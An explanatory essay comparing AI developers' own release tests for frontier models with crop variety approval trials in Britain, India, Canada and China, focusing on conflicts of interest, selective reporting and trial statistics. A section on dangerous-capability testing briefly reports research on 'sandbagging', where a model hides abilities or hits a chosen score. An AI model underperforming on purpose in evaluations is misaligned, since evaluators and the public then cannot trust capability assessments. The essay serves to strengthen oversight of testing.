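# How to keep AI developers' own release tests honest, with crop variety approval as the comparison

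## What is a release test, and why does it matter who runs it?

A release test is a test whose result helps decide whether a product may go on sale or into general use. Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, run most of the release tests on those models themselves, and they benefit from good results. Seed breeders are in much the same position. A breeder is the company or public institute that develops a variety, which is a distinct, named type of a crop, such as one kind of wheat or rice. The breeder knows the variety best and has the most to gain from its success. Decades ago, many governments responded by giving part of the testing and nearly all of the decisions to someone other than the breeder. Some later loosened these arrangements, and critics dispute others, so the record includes failures as well as rules.

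A developer-run evaluation is any test that the organisation wanting to release the product has designed, carried out or interpreted. By this definition, a company that hires an outside laboratory to run a test is still testing its own product if it writes the questions or interprets the results.

The release gate is the point at which someone decides, based on test results, whether a product may be released. The law sets this gate for British wheat. Under *The Seeds (National Lists of Varieties) Regulations 2001*, a public authority must base its acceptance of a variety on official measures, particularly growing trials, which it carries out itself or has others carry out on its behalf. It must also be satisfied that the variety is distinct, uniform, stable and of satisfactory "value for cultivation and use", or VCU. VCU trials compare the candidate with established varieties, called check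 varieties, grown beside it. Anyone who markets an unlisted variety risks prosecution, according to the government's guidance page, *Add a new plant variety to the Great Britain and Northern Ireland Variety Lists*. For a frontier AI model, the company that built it usually makes the release decision.

### Four jobs

Taking a product from idea to release involves four jobs: making it, testing it, judging the result and deciding whether to release it. Judging means working out whether the data are sound and meet the standard. It is easily confused with deciding, which means having the power to refuse release. The table shows who does each job in four cases.

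| Product | Makes it | Tests it | Judges the result | Decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British wheat variety | A breeder | Crop institutes, trial companies and breeders, in trials that the breeders' society organises | Niab, a crop research institute, reviews the data and sets standards | Committees of government officials |
| Indian rice variety from a public institute | An institute of the Indian Council of Agricultural Research (ICAR) | ICAR's national rice project, at centres across the country | The rice project's group meeting | A central or state government committee |
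| Chinese maize variety, tested by its own company | A licensed seed company | The same company | A national or provincial expert committee | The same committee |
| Frontier AI model | The AI developer | Mostly the developer, sometimes with outside testers | The developer, against its own policy | The developer |

In Britain, plant breeders run some of the official variety trials themselves. The British Society of Plant Breeders (BSPB), the industry's own association, organises the trials with the authorities' permission, and its *Variety Trials* page lists plant breeders among those who carry them out. The official procedures for the 2027 harvest, *Great Britain and Northern Ireland Variety List Trials* (2026), list 17 winter wheat sites. Breeding companies run seven of these, with two run by KWS and one each by RAGT, Limagrain, DSV, Elsoms and Saaten Union. A breeder's staff may therefore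 weigh the harvest of their own candidate variety alongside a rival's.

The division of the remaining work keeps this from being self-certification. Under the official protocol, *United Kingdom National List Trials* (2016), the organisation that handles the data specifies the plot layout, independent inspectors check the trials, and a further body reviews the results and recommends which data to leave out. Officials from the UK's four administrations then make the routine decisions on varieties.

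In India the overlap is at the level of the parent council, ICAR, whose institutes bred two gene-edited rice varieties and whose rice project tested them. In November 2025, India's Press Information Bureau carried ICAR's reply to critics, which defended the results and described the project as the country's sole agency for evaluating rice varieties and recommending them for release. Project staff send out the entries under code, so that the people growing them should not know whose they are, and a government committee makes the final decision, but ICAR is still responsible for both the varieties and the tests.

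In China, most candidate varieties go through government-run trials. But the agriculture ministry's guide to "green channel" approval trials allows a company whose licence covers breeding, production and sale to test varieties it bred itself, on a plan modelled on the official one. Under the ministry's *Measures for the Approval of Major Crop Varieties* (2016), national and provincial committees of specialists still decide whether to approve these varieties, but they rely on figures the company produced.

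Only the last row has the same organisation in every column. AI developers give their own decisions some structure through a safety framework, a published policy on which test results call for safeguards or delay. The framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must put stronger safeguards in place. One threshold might be the ability to give a novice real help with a biological weapon. The developer reports its tests and safeguards in a system card, which it usually publishes at release.

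The last term, elicitation, means trying to draw out a model's full ability in a test, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and further training. Testers need it because developers do not program a model's abilities line by line. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) explain in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that better prompts or tools can bring out behaviour that the developers did not expect or had tried to prevent.

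### What early release is worth

A breeder spends years developing a variety before selling any seed. According to Mumm's textbook chapter, *Launching Improved Cultivars*, breeders usually recover their costs through legal protection that stops competitors from selling the variety, typically for 20 years. In Britain, sales cannot begin until the variety is on the list. The breeder pays for the testing, which takes two years for wheat. *Fees for variety listing and plant breeders' rights* sets a one-off charge of £598 and a yearly management fee of £173, with the cost of the tests on top. Winter wheat seed that arrives after 15 September misses that year's trials. A breeder who has to repeat a season loses a year of sales as well as the fees, and competitors use the year to bring out something better.

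Public institutes have less money at stake, but they still want credit for their science and want farmers to use it. In its reply to critics, ICAR wrote that its two rice varieties "should reach farmers' fields as quickly as possible" and called holding them back an injustice to farmers. ICAR may be right about the rice, but it also runs the trials.

An AI developer's gain comes sooner and doesn't last as long. A new model attracts most of its subscribers, business customers and investors while it is ahead of rival models, which may be only a matter of months. A bad result on a safety test threatens all of this, because the developer may have to postpone the launch or add safeguards that cost money and turn away some legitimate users.

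The two cases also differ in whom a mistake harms. A farmer who buys a poor wheat variety sees it at harvest and can buy from someone else next year, so breeders have a commercial reason to be careful. If a model helps a stranger break into a hospital's computers, the developer's paying customers may never notice anything wrong. The market therefore corrects this kind of error only weakly, although a scandal would hurt the developer and many of the people who work on safety tests care about the answer for its own sake. Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that the more important it is to prevent a harm, the more it matters that whoever builds the test has an interest in preventing it. They would give public bodies a larger role where neither AI companies nor their outside testers have that interest.

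### Bias without fraud

Plain cheating is only part of the problem, though governments do have to deal with it. In measures on crop varieties issued in May 2025, China's agriculture ministry ordered officials to bar anyone who falsifies data from running trials, and to refuse approval to varieties with untrue data. A rule like this catches invented numbers but not true numbers that come from convenient testing choices.

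The three choices that matter most are what to test, how hard to look, and when to stop. When choosing what to test, a breeder can favour sites whose soil suits the candidate variety, and an AI developer can favour dangers it already knows how to handle.

Choosing when to stop is the easiest to quantify. Suppose a candidate is exactly as good as the check variety, so that it has an even chance of coming out ahead in any season. A breeder who runs up to three seasons and stops at the first good one will have a good season to report unless all three go badly, and the chance of that is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. So a variety with no advantage gets a favourable report seven times out of eight, even though every figure in the report is correct.

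None of this has to be intentional. People look for faults in results that disappoint them and tend to accept welcome ones. If a model does badly on a programming test that its developer expected it to pass, engineers will suspect the test software and check it line by line. If the model does badly on a test of its skill at breaking into computers, the same engineers have much less reason to suspect a fault, even though that result might be just as wrong.

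### Wanting a high score and wanting a low one

A breeder wants a high yield figure. It can cheat or pick favourable sites to get one, but careless testing does not reliably help. Patchy sowing or flooded plots make the figures noisier, which can hide a real advantage as easily as create a false one.

An AI developer wants high scores on tests of usefulness, as a plant breeder does in yield trials, so it has every reason to use the best prompts, supply good tools and allow many attempts. On tests of dangerous ability, it wants low scores because they keep the model under the capability threshold. A model can therefore pass these tests because the developer tested it weakly.

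Suppose a model can carry out some harmful task but succeeds on only 2% of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably see it fail. With the same model, ten independent attempts give about an 18% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give about 87%. A report that the model "did not complete the task" therefore means very little unless the reader knows how many attempts the testers made, with what tools, and how skilfully they wrote the prompts. Unlike wheat, a model may also score low because it is hiding what it can do. Thurnherr and colleagues point to research on "sandbagging", which found that prompting or training can make a model hide particular abilities or hit a chosen score.

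Variety testing has a milder version of this problem with disease resistance. The breeder wants little infection, and a dry, disease-free year can make a susceptible variety look resistant. British testers therefore introduce the disease themselves. Under the *Great Britain and Northern Ireland Variety List Trials* procedures, they assess eyespot, a disease of the stem base, only in plots they have deliberately infected. If a breeder claims resistance to fusarium ear blight and asks for the test, the testers apply fungal spores to the flowering wheat and mist it with water to encourage infection. Elicitation in an AI test likewise creates the conditions in which a bad property would appear, so that not finding it is evidence that the model lacks it.

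### The case for developer-run testing

The arguments for leaving tests with AI developers are stronger than the conflict of interest might suggest. The first is that developers have the most access to the model. Some tests may require retraining it, switching off its safeguards or examining its inner workings, and before release only the developer can freely do this. Elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full abilities, also tends to take trial and error on the specific model.

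The strongest argument for having developers write the tests is their skill. Thurnherr and colleagues observe that much of the expertise needed to build good tests sits in private companies, and they count this and low cost as the two advantages of having developers write them. When a danger is near and no adequate test exists, they would give the work to whoever can finish it soonest. They describe government agencies as cautious with public money and slow to build capacity in new fields.

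The need for secrecy can favor testing by the developer or by a government. A developer has a legitimate interest in keeping an unreleased model from competitors, and every outside tester adds a possible source of leaks. But a serious test about biological weapons may draw on classified material that governments hold and most companies aren't allowed to see.

Having outsiders run the tests would not remove the conflict of interest either, because a testing firm that depends on contracts from AI companies has a reason to keep them happy.

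Developers can partly solve the problems of access and secrecy by letting outsiders work on their premises and computers, or through a special connection that gives deeper access than ordinary customers get. Skill and speed are harder to supply from outside, at least for now, which is a good reason for developers to do much of the testing. It is a much weaker reason for them to judge the results and decide on release as well. British breeders grow a large share of the official wheat plots, presumably because they have the skill, but they don't judge the results or decide which varieties are approved.

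This separation is harder to manage for AI. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that building, running and interpreting a test often overlap, and that reading a result correctly can take detailed knowledge of how the test was built. An outside judge would need the developer's working records, and probably some of its staff's time, to make sense of the scores.

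## How do official trials test a crop variety?

Breeders grow many of the plots in Britain's official wheat trials, so the system has to get fair figures from people with a stake in the result. To see how, suppose a company has bred a winter wheat that has beaten the established varieties in its own fields for several years, and now wants to sell it.

### Proving that it is a new variety

The breeder applies by 31 August to the Animal and Plant Health Agency (APHA), the government body that administers variety listing, and supplies seed by mid-September. Two sets of tests then run at the same time, as *Add a new plant variety to the Great Britain and Northern Ireland* explains. The VCU trials measure how well the wheat performs, while the tests of distinctness, uniformity and stability (DUS) establish whether it is a separate variety.

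Under *The Seeds (National Lists of Varieties) Regulations 2001*, a variety is distinct if at least one important characteristic clearly separates it from every variety already known when the breeder applied. It is uniform if its plants are alike apart from very few aberrations, and stable if it still fits its description after repeated propagation. None of these conditions measures yield, so a wheat could meet all three and yield very little. Testing for distinctness can take a lot of land because the candidate has to differ from every known variety. BioSS, the Scottish statistics institute that designs the official wheat trials, notes that DNA fingerprints can reduce the number of varieties that testers need to grow beside the candidate.

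DUS testing also protects the VCU trials against breeders sending seed of a better variety than the one they mean to sell. Whoever prepares the trial seed must keep back 200 grams of every variety, and APHA picks samples for the DUS centre to authenticate. Under the *Great Britain and Northern Ireland Variety List Trials* procedures, a candidate's VCU tests are invalid if more than 10% of its plants are off-types (plants that do not match the variety).

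Breeders pay £1,194.56 a year for DUS testing of wheat, according to *Fees for variety listing and plant breeders' rights*, and BSPB, the breeders' society, charges a separate fee for the VCU trials. The trials run on full cost recovery, according to the trade magazine Seed World. Breeders cannot pay a more lenient tester instead. *VCU protocols and procedures for testing agricultural crops* (2015), which APHA still updates, lists BSPB as the organiser for every crop except potatoes.

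### Growing it beside known varieties

To pass on VCU, the wheat must have qualities that, "taken as a whole", offer a "clear improvement" on varieties already listed, at least for production in some region. The authorities may disregard a weakness if the variety is superior in other ways, so a wheat with a moderate yield might pass because of its disease resistance or baking quality. The regulations set no minimum yield, so much depends on the judgment of the experts who read the results.

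The trials measure more than yield. Growers must also record how far the crop leans or falls over, how much disease it carries and how well it survives the winter, and a laboratory measures grain density. The breeder can ask for extra tests, such as protein content or bread-making quality, but cannot opt out of the compulsory ones. The 17 winter wheat sites for the 2027 harvest run from Kent to Angus. All have plots treated with fungicide, and six also have untreated plots, where differences in disease resistance can affect the yield.

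The candidates grow beside check varieties, which British documents call controls. The five current checks for winter wheat are RGT Hexton and Champion for animal feed, Skyfall and KWS Extase for bread, and Bamford for biscuits. According to *VCU trials* (2024), APHA's guidance for the people who run trials, the checks link this year's candidates to listed varieties from earlier years. If a candidate beats Champion by 300 kg per hectare this year, and an older variety beat Champion by 100 kg three years ago, the candidate is about 200 kg ahead of the older variety, even though the two were never grown in the same trial.

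This works only while the check's own performance doesn't decline. If a new strain of rust overcomes Champion's resistance, Champion's untreated yield falls and every candidate looks better beside it. Growing several checks reduces the problem, and officials also revise the list of checks, as they did in April 2026.

BioSS draws up the planting plan and assigns varieties to plots at random, so a company that runs a site cannot choose the best soil for its own candidate. Each variety gets at least two plots at a site. Soil varies across a field, so the plots for a full set of varieties may not share the same conditions. In trials of 15 or more varieties, BioSS normally divides each set into small blocks of neighbouring plots and adjusts the results for differences between blocks. Growers may not move a variety out of its block. If one ends up in the wrong place, the statisticians treat its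 plot as missing.

Random planting does not remove every bias. BioSS found that tall varieties in winter barley trials were stunting the shorter ones next to them. Even if nobody cheated, a tall candidate could therefore look better than it would in a farmer's field, where all its neighbours are equally tall. The plans now group barley varieties by type, as a rough way of separating them by height, and place buffer plots between the groups.

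### Why one field and one season are not enough

Official trials are supposed to predict how a variety will perform across its target environment, the region and growing conditions it is intended for. A variety that does best in one field may have done so because of the field, the weather or luck. APHA's guidance therefore calls for trials in each of two years, at places representative of where farmers will grow the crop.

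Weather that cuts every yield equally does no harm to the comparison, because the check suffers as much as the candidate. The trouble comes from conditions that suit some varieties better than others. Plant breeders have a standard formula for how uncertain this makes a variety's average. With *l* sites, *y* years and *r* plots of the variety at each site, the variance of the average is:

V(GL)/l + V(GY)/y + V(GLY)/(l·y) + V(e)/(l·y·r)

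G stands for genotype, the variety's genetic make-up, L for location and Y for year. In words, the four terms are:

- **V(GL)**, the lasting fit between variety and site. A wheat may do well on heavy clay every year, for example.
- **V(GY)**, the fit between variety and year. A mild winter may help a tender variety at every site in the country.
- **V(GLY)**, the fit between the variety and one site in one particular year, such as a storm that hits one field just as this variety is flowering.
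- **V(e)**, the remaining differences between plots in the same field, from patchy soil, pigeons or uneven sowing.

Suppose these variances are 4, 2, 6 and 12, in units of (100 kg/ha)², and each site has three plots of the variety. For one site in one year, the formula gives 4 + 2 + 6 + 12/3 = 16. The standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the error, is √16 = 4 units, or 400 kg/ha. The table gives the results for other plans.

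| Sites | Years | Plots per site | Variance | Standard deviation (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 + 2 + 6 + 4 = 16 | 400 |
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 4 + 2 + 6 + 0.4 = 12.4 | 352 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 0.4 + 2 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 3.4 | 184 |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 0.4 + 1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.9 | 138 |
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.12 + 0.08 = 1.0 | 100 |

Thirty plots in a single field are hardly better than three, because they all share the same soil and the same summer. Spreading those thirty plots over ten sites cuts the error by nearly half. But adding sites can't remove the error that comes from testing in only one year. Even with unlimited sites, a single season leaves a standard deviation of 141 kg, slightly worse than ten sites over two years. This is the argument for making breeders wait a second year, although they lose a season's sales.

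Two years of trials still leave plenty of doubt. The check's average is uncertain as well, so the standard deviation of the gap between the candidate and a single check is larger, at about 195 kg per hectare. For the gap between the candidate and the average of five checks, it is about 151 kg. Errors of that size could easily hide a true advantage of 100 kg, or 1% of a ten-tonne crop. Testing therefore continues after listing, and BioSS describes up to three more years of trials for the Recommended List, which helps farmers choose among varieties that are already legal to sell. The last row of the table shows what five years of trials in total would achieve on these figures.

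### Dropping sites after harvest

The formula assumes that the report includes every site. Suppose a candidate is exactly as good as the check, and the difference between them at each of ten sites varies independently around zero, in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 500 kg per hectare. If the report includes all ten sites, the average difference will be zero, give or take about 158 kg. If the breeder looks at the harvest and reports only the five sites where the candidate did best against the check, the average difference will be about 0.74 standard deviations above zero. On average, the report will then show an advantage of about 370 kg per hectare that doesn't exist.

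Removing only the worst site creates an average advantage of about 85 kg, and removing the worst two creates one of about 159 kg. Adding more sites doesn't solve the problem. The best half of a very large number of sites would show an advantage of about 400 kg, and the report would look more convincing because it included so many sites.

A breeder can exclude the trials where a candidate variety did badly and believe every exclusion is justified. Most fields have some fault, such as a wet corner or a patch that rabbits have eaten, so a breeder who checks for faults only in those trials will usually find some.

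Britain's best protection against this is to inspect trials before harvest, when inspectors do not yet know which candidate varieties would do badly in them. The Agriculture and Horticulture Development Board (AHDB), a public body that farmers and grain businesses fund through a levy, inspects the wheat trials. Its inspectors visit each trial at least once between May and July and rate it as good, satisfactory, of concern or proposed for abandonment. If they find a problem, they must notify BSPB, the grower, the statisticians and APHA within five working days.

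Once the yields are in, BioSS compares each plot's yield with what the rest of the trial would predict, and queries any plot more than 2.8 standard deviations away. Chance alone would put about one plot in a hundred outside that range. The rule flags suspiciously high yields as well as low ones, whereas a breeder with a favourite variety would be less likely to question its high yields. BioSS also checks the trial's coefficient of variation, which expresses the unexplained scatter between plots as a percentage of the average yield. A high figure means that the trial was too noisy to provide much information about any of its varieties.

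AHDB then decides which results to leave out, with advice from BioSS. It must consult the person who ran the trial, who may work for one of the breeders, and discuss the proposed data at a review meeting with BSPB before finalising them. Interested parties therefore have a say after the yields are known, which seems to be the weakest point in the British procedure. There is a practical limit on how far one breeder could exploit this, because removing a whole site removes the results for every candidate grown there, including rivals that did well. Individual plots are easier to exploit. Growers must mark a missing plot with an asterisk and normally explain it. They may not enter a zero, which would count as a complete crop failure.

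AHDB must also scrutinise sites whose results differ sharply from the rest. This can catch muddled plots, but an odd result may also be correct. A site on chalk might rank the varieties differently because chalk suits some of them better, and V(GL) measures this kind of variation. Leaving out such a site would make the remaining results agree more closely but would make them less useful to farmers on chalk.

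### Who watches the growers and the organiser

Everyone can read the rules before the trials begin. The procedures for wheat that farmers will harvest in 2027 came out in April 2026, several months before sowing, with a list of changes from the previous version. They cover plot size, seed rate, spraying, how to score each disease and where to put the trial. The field must have reasonably even soil of a kind on which local farmers grow cereals, and it should lie away from trees and hedges. If growers don't do something the procedures say they "must" do, that counts as non-compliance, and BSPB has a week to pass any report of it to APHA. Where the procedures say "should", growers may do otherwise for sound technical reasons.

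The trials are not blind. BSPB has to label the seed with the variety's name or the breeder's reference, whereas India's national rice project uses codes. A company growing its own candidate therefore knows which plots it wants to do well. This probably matters less for yield, which a machine weighs, than for traits that someone scores by eye, such as winter damage on a scale from 1 to 9.

Using many growers limits how much any one of them could bias the results. If both of KWS's winter wheat sites favoured a KWS candidate by 500 kg per hectare, the candidate's average over all 17 sites that year would rise by only about 59 kg, and the two sites might stand out from the other fifteen. A breeder who ran all the sites with the same bias would raise its candidate's average by the full 500 kg, and there would be no other growers' sites to compare the results against.

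Government supervision of the arrangement is fairly light. *Procedures for DUS and VCU official supervision trials audit* (2024) sets the annual audit rate at 10% of major-crop trials and 5% of minor-crop trials. Officials choose the trials partly at random and partly by risk. They conduct most audits by correspondence. The trial operator fills in a checklist, and AHDB and BSPB supply the supporting evidence, so officials check BSPB's trials partly on BSPB's own paperwork. However, they receive AHDB's inspection reports separately, and at least once every three years someone from, or nominated by, the national committee that proposes decisions examines the inspectors' records.

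So the arrangement depends more on the division of work among BioSS, AHDB and rival breeders than on government inspectors. The record does not show how often anyone has tried to get around it.

### The decision

After the second year's harvest, APHA's timetable allows 40 working days from the first analysis to publication. Niab, the crop research institute that reviews the data, has ten of those days to combine the results, and technical experts have another ten to make recommendations. The National List and Seeds Committee, on which the UK's four administrations sit, then has two days to propose accepting or refusing each variety.

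The proposal to accept or refuse a variety appears in the official monthly *Seeds Gazette*, and objectors have 14 days to respond. Technical experts and two official committees review their submissions. Anyone affected can then appeal to the Plant Varieties and Seeds Tribunal, which is independent of the officials who made the decision. An accepted variety stays on the list until the end of the tenth year after its acceptance, and the breeder can apply to extend this period.

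### Canada's committees

In Canada, growers and buyers of a crop vote alongside plant breeders on which varieties to recommend. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency (CFIA)'s *Model Operating Procedures* for recommending committees divides the seats equally among three groups: those who develop and assess varieties, those who grow the crop, and those who trade or process it. In the CFIA's example, each group has seven of the 21 votes, so breeders can't carry a decision alone. A CFIA official called the Registrar makes the final decision.

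Each committee sets its standards in advance. Unless the committee chooses another margin, a candidate must at least equal the average of the check varieties in the same trials on every required trait. Candidates that meet every standard pass together in a single vote, a practice the CFIA recommends to reduce conflicts of interest. The default standard makes no allowance for uncertainty in trial averages, so a candidate truly identical to the checks would fall short on any one trait about half the time.

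A breeder whose variety misses a standard can ask the committee to "set aside the rules" and weigh the variety's strengths against its weaknesses. This may allow approval of a good variety that missed the standard by chance, but it also gives the committee back the discretion that fixed standards were meant to limit. Committee members with a stake in the variety decide for themselves whether to abstain.

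The committees also accept data from trials that breeders run privately, on conditions meant to keep breeders from leaving out sites where their variety did poorly. The breeder must tell the committee about a trial so that it can arrange seed of the check varieties and visit the field, which makes a disappointing trial hard to hide. The breeder must also use the same protocols as the committee's own trials and submit "all valid data generated". A trial's validity depends largely on its coefficient of variation, a measure of how noisy the trial was, for which each committee sets a limit of 20% or less. A breeder therefore can't discard a site just because the variety did worse than the check.

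The rules are looser about withdrawal. A breeder can ask to withdraw a candidate from the trials or from the committee's assessment, and if the committee agrees, its later formal documents omit the results. This does no harm if the breeder abandons the variety, but if the breeder resubmits it in a better year, the committee may judge it without the results from the earlier bad season.

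## What happened when China let seed companies run their own approval trials?

In Britain and Canada, outsiders check the fields of breeders who test their own varieties. In 2016 China gave breeders more freedom, letting large seed companies organise the entire approval trial for a variety they had bred and smaller ones do the same in groups. This is much closer to an AI developer testing its own model, although in China a committee of specialists still decides on approval.

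By 2021 China was approving about six times as many maize varieties a year as in 2015. This rise is poor evidence that companies cheated, because China changed several other rules at the same time. Some companies may well have cheated, and in 2023 the agriculture ministry named 38 bodies for running irregular trials.

### Too few places in the official trials

China set up its approval system in the 1980s, when government institutes did all the crop breeding. Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Impact of Seed Regulation Reform on Licensing Fees of Varieties in China* that, for 28 crops, nobody could sell a new variety until it had passed a unified national or provincial trial. Approval covered only a designated area, so a company with an approved maize variety had to repeat the trials to sell it in the next province, even if growing conditions there were the same.

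Private companies began breeding more varieties after the first Seed Law opened the market in 2000, and the official trials could not take them all. The Huagu Institute, a think tank founded by biotechnology and farming businesses, argues that the extra varieties put a heavy financial burden on the government bodies that ran the trials. Officials responded by reducing approvals, according to the institute's report, translated in The East is Read's *Government grip on crop breeding threatens both yield and innovation*. Between 2010 and 2015, annual approvals fell from 550 to 486 for rice and from 650 to 622 for maize.

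Xiang and colleagues write that the shortage of trial places led to rent-seeking, in which people who control access use it for their own gain, though they give no cases or figures. They add that farmers never grew many of the approved varieties. So the old system had its own conflicts of interest, and its approvals were a doubtful guide to what farmers needed.

Some official trials still limit entries. The Chongqing seed station's *Notice on Entries for the 2024 Rice, Maize and Soybean Variety Trials* (2023) provided four groups of plots for late-maturing rice and two for ordinary maize on the plains and hills. New candidates could enter these groups only if they had been recommended from a joint comparison that companies ran the year before.

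### The green channel and the consortiums

Legislators revised the Seed Law in November 2015, and the ministry issued detailed measures in 2016. The reform cut the number of crops that need approval from 28 to five: rice, maize, wheat, soybean and cotton. For these five, it gave companies two ways to run their own trials.

The "green channel" is open to companies that do everything from breeding to sale. Under the agriculture ministry's guide, a company must first have compared its variety with others for at least two seasons, at 20 or more sites a year for rice, wheat and maize. A company with results from a provincial approval trial can skip these comparisons. Twenty sites is demanding, but the company runs the comparisons itself, as it does the approval trial. When it writes its own plan for the approval trial, it may also simplify the official one.

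Smaller companies can form a consortium, with or without public institutes, and test their varieties together. The stated purpose in Shaanxi province's 2022 rules is to add trial capacity and speed up the arrival of new varieties. A consortium there needs at least five members, each with its own variety in the trial. It must use at least as many sites as the province does, in different counties, and the provincial seed station reviews its plan. The members or their contractors grow the plots. Outside laboratories test grain quality, disease resistance and DNA, and the consortium must keep its raw data so that officials can trace them.

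Consortium members choose their partners, which removes some of the protection that rivalry gives in Britain. Each candidate has to do well against the check variety, so all the members gain if the check does badly. Shaanxi responds by punishing every member if one fakes data with serious consequences. The province refuses that member's applications for any approval trial for three years and bars the others from consortium trials of that crop for two. The safeguards are weaker for the reference seed, the sample that shows which variety the consortium tested. Members give it to the consortium's own lead organisation in the first year, and the seed station receives it only in the second.

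The official channel also includes some self-testing. Under Inner Mongolia's *2026 Rice Variety Trial Plan*, candidates start in a regional trial with three small plots of each variety at a site. Those that do well go on to a production trial with one large plot per variety, which the applicant runs and whose data it vouches for.

### From hundreds of varieties to thousands

According to Xiang and colleagues, annual approvals of maize and rice, the two main crops, stayed at around 500 each for more than a decade from 2005, then rose sharply from 2017. In the table, the totals for 2000 and 2021 come from Xiang and colleagues, and the other totals come from the Huagu Institute. The last column counts only national maize approvals and comes from an investment report by Guosen Securities, a Chinese broker.

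| Year | Rice, all approvals | Maize, all approvals | Maize, national approvals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 279 | 150 | – |
| 2010 | 550 | 650 | 24 |
| 2015 | 486 | 622 | 55 |
| 2021 | 2,287 | 3,779 | 913 |
| 2022 | 2,011 | 3,061 | 827 |

Guosen attributes the jump in national approvals to the green channel, but that can explain only part of the rise in total approvals. Between 2015 and 2021, annual maize approvals rose by 3,157 in total, while national approvals rose by 858. If the sources count approvals the same way, provinces granted nearly three-quarters of the additional ones. Provinces also had their own company and consortium trials, but none of these sources gives the number of varieties approved through them.

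More trial places would have raised the number of approvals even if every company had been honest. Suppose half of all candidates deserve approval and the official trials have room for 100, so officials approve 50. If company trials make room for another 500, officials approve 300 in total. As an indication of how much room the new channels added, in 2023 three consortiums and three rice companies in Chongqing took on 61 varieties beyond those in the official trials, according to the Chongqing seed station.

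More trials also produce more honest mistakes. Suppose one in ten varieties that are no better than the check is approved by luck. Testing a hundred such varieties would lead to about ten mistaken approvals, and testing a thousand would lead to about a hundred. China could therefore have approved many more mediocre varieties even if the quality of the trials didn't decline.

### Other rules that changed

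The reform also let a company sell an approved variety in another province with similar growing conditions by registering it there, without new approval trials. According to its agriculture department, Henan province registered 34 varieties this way in 2025, 91% below its 2018 peak, so the peak must have been about 380. It is unclear whether the national totals include such registrations. Even if they don't, companies had more reason to apply for provincial approval, because a single approval could now open several markets.

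Xiang and colleagues note that the new rules also put less weight on yield and required little of special types such as glutinous rice, silage maize and popcorn. So a low-yielding variety on the approved list is not evidence that its trial was rigged. The rice variety Jinrui 15 came up for approval in 2026 even though it yielded 3.44% less than the check variety over two years in Yunnan's official trials. Yunnan's *2026 Preliminary Review of Rice, Wheat, Soybean and Maize Varieties* gives it the top grade for grain quality and records moderate resistance to rice blast, a fungal disease.

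A company can also make a small change to a successful variety, give it a new name and put it through the trials. These near-copies crowd the market and take sales from the original breeder. Stricter checks on yield data won't stop them, because a copy of a good variety will probably do well in an honest trial too.

Officials have tried to stop them by other means. Guosen reports that from October 2021, a new maize variety seeking national approval had to differ from existing ones at four or more DNA marker sites, and a new rice variety at three or more. Guosen expected this and stronger breeders' rights to relieve the glut significantly. National maize approvals fell to 774 in 2023 but rose to 888 in 2024. In June 2026 the agriculture ministry listed the first crops for a rule that gives the owner of an original variety rights over varieties closely derived from it. The list includes rice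 and wheat but not maize, which had the larger surge in approvals.

### What companies paid for varieties

If approval had become less meaningful, one might expect the price of an approved variety to fall. Most Chinese seed companies sell at least some varieties that someone else bred, and pay the breeder a licence fee. Xiang and colleagues surveyed 115 companies in 19 provinces in 2019 and obtained details of 205 licences. Their main analysis uses 86 fixed-fee contracts for maize and rice, 57 signed before 2017 and 29 from 2017 to 2019. When a company gave only a price range, they generally used the midpoint.

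After adjustment for inflation, the average fee was 0.94 million yuan in the earlier contracts and 0.76 million in the later ones, a fall of about 19%. But the two groups might have included different kinds of variety or buyer, so Xiang and colleagues also estimated this equation:

ln(fee) = β₀ + β₁ · Policy + β₂ · Controls + ε

Policy is 1 for a licence bought in 2017 or later and 0 for an earlier one. The controls include the crop, the variety's age and trial yield, the buyer's size, whether the licence was exclusive, and a steady trend over time. The last term, ε, is what the other terms don't explain.

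Their estimate of β₁ is −0.46, which means that the fee was e^−0.46, or 0.63, times what it would otherwise have been, a fall of about 37%. They describe it as a fall of nearly half, which treats a change in the logarithm of the fee as a percentage change. Their most striking result, that fees for conventional (non-hybrid) rice fell by nearly 100%, contains the same error. The correct figure is about 63%, and it is based on eight contracts.

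The main estimate is also very uncertain. Its p-value is 0.119, so if the reform had no effect, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 12% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs roughly from a fall of 65% to a rise of 13%. Xiang and colleagues also matched earlier contracts with similar later ones, which gave an estimate of −0.43, or a fall of about 35%, with a p-value of 0.002.

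Matching doesn't account for other events around 2017, however. Guosen reports that maize prices fell quickly from 2016 as China ran down its stocks, and that farmers are more willing to buy good seed when growing maize pays well. The fall in maize prices alone may have led seed companies to pay less for maize varieties. The steady time trend in the equation would not capture such a sudden drop.

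If the reform did reduce fees, either competition or distrust could explain the drop, and the fees alone don't show which did. Xiang and colleagues favour competition, since companies had far more varieties to choose from and could more easily get their own approved. But the yield figures in the equation come from the approval trials. If those trials became less reliable, distrustful buyers would have paid less for the same stated yield, and the equation would have attributed the difference to the reform.

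### What the inspectors found

The enforcement record is more direct evidence, though officials have published few details. In November 2022 Chongqing's seed station reported on a clean-up of green-channel and consortium trials that the national agency in charge of variety trials had asked it to carry out. Its experts checked whether the fields were suitable and the growers were following the plan. The station recommended scrapping sites with irregular fields, where shade and drought had badly affected the plots. These problems reflect carelessness and aren't evidence of cheating.

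In April 2023 the ministry named 38 bodies for irregularities in national green-channel and consortium trials, according to a Chongqing seed station bulletin. The bulletin doesn't identify the bodies, describe what they did wrong, or give the total number running such trials, so 38 could be most of them or a small minority. The Chinese word for "irregular" (不规范) covers both sloppy work and fraud, but the bulletin treats them differently. Growers must correct poor practice where they can, and officials scrap sites whose faults seriously affect the results. Anyone who fakes data faces the penalties in the approval rules.

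In its May 2025 measures, the ministry kept company trials but tightened supervision. It told officials to make unannounced visits to green-channel, consortium and special-type trials, and to have inspectors from different places check each other's areas. Officials must verify a variety's breeding history and DNA report before it enters a trial. The penalty for serious violations is a three-year ban on trials and approvals in the ecological zone concerned. A company that sells in several zones could continue in the others, so the ban's deterrent effect depends partly on how much business the company does in the banned zone, and partly on the chance of getting caught.

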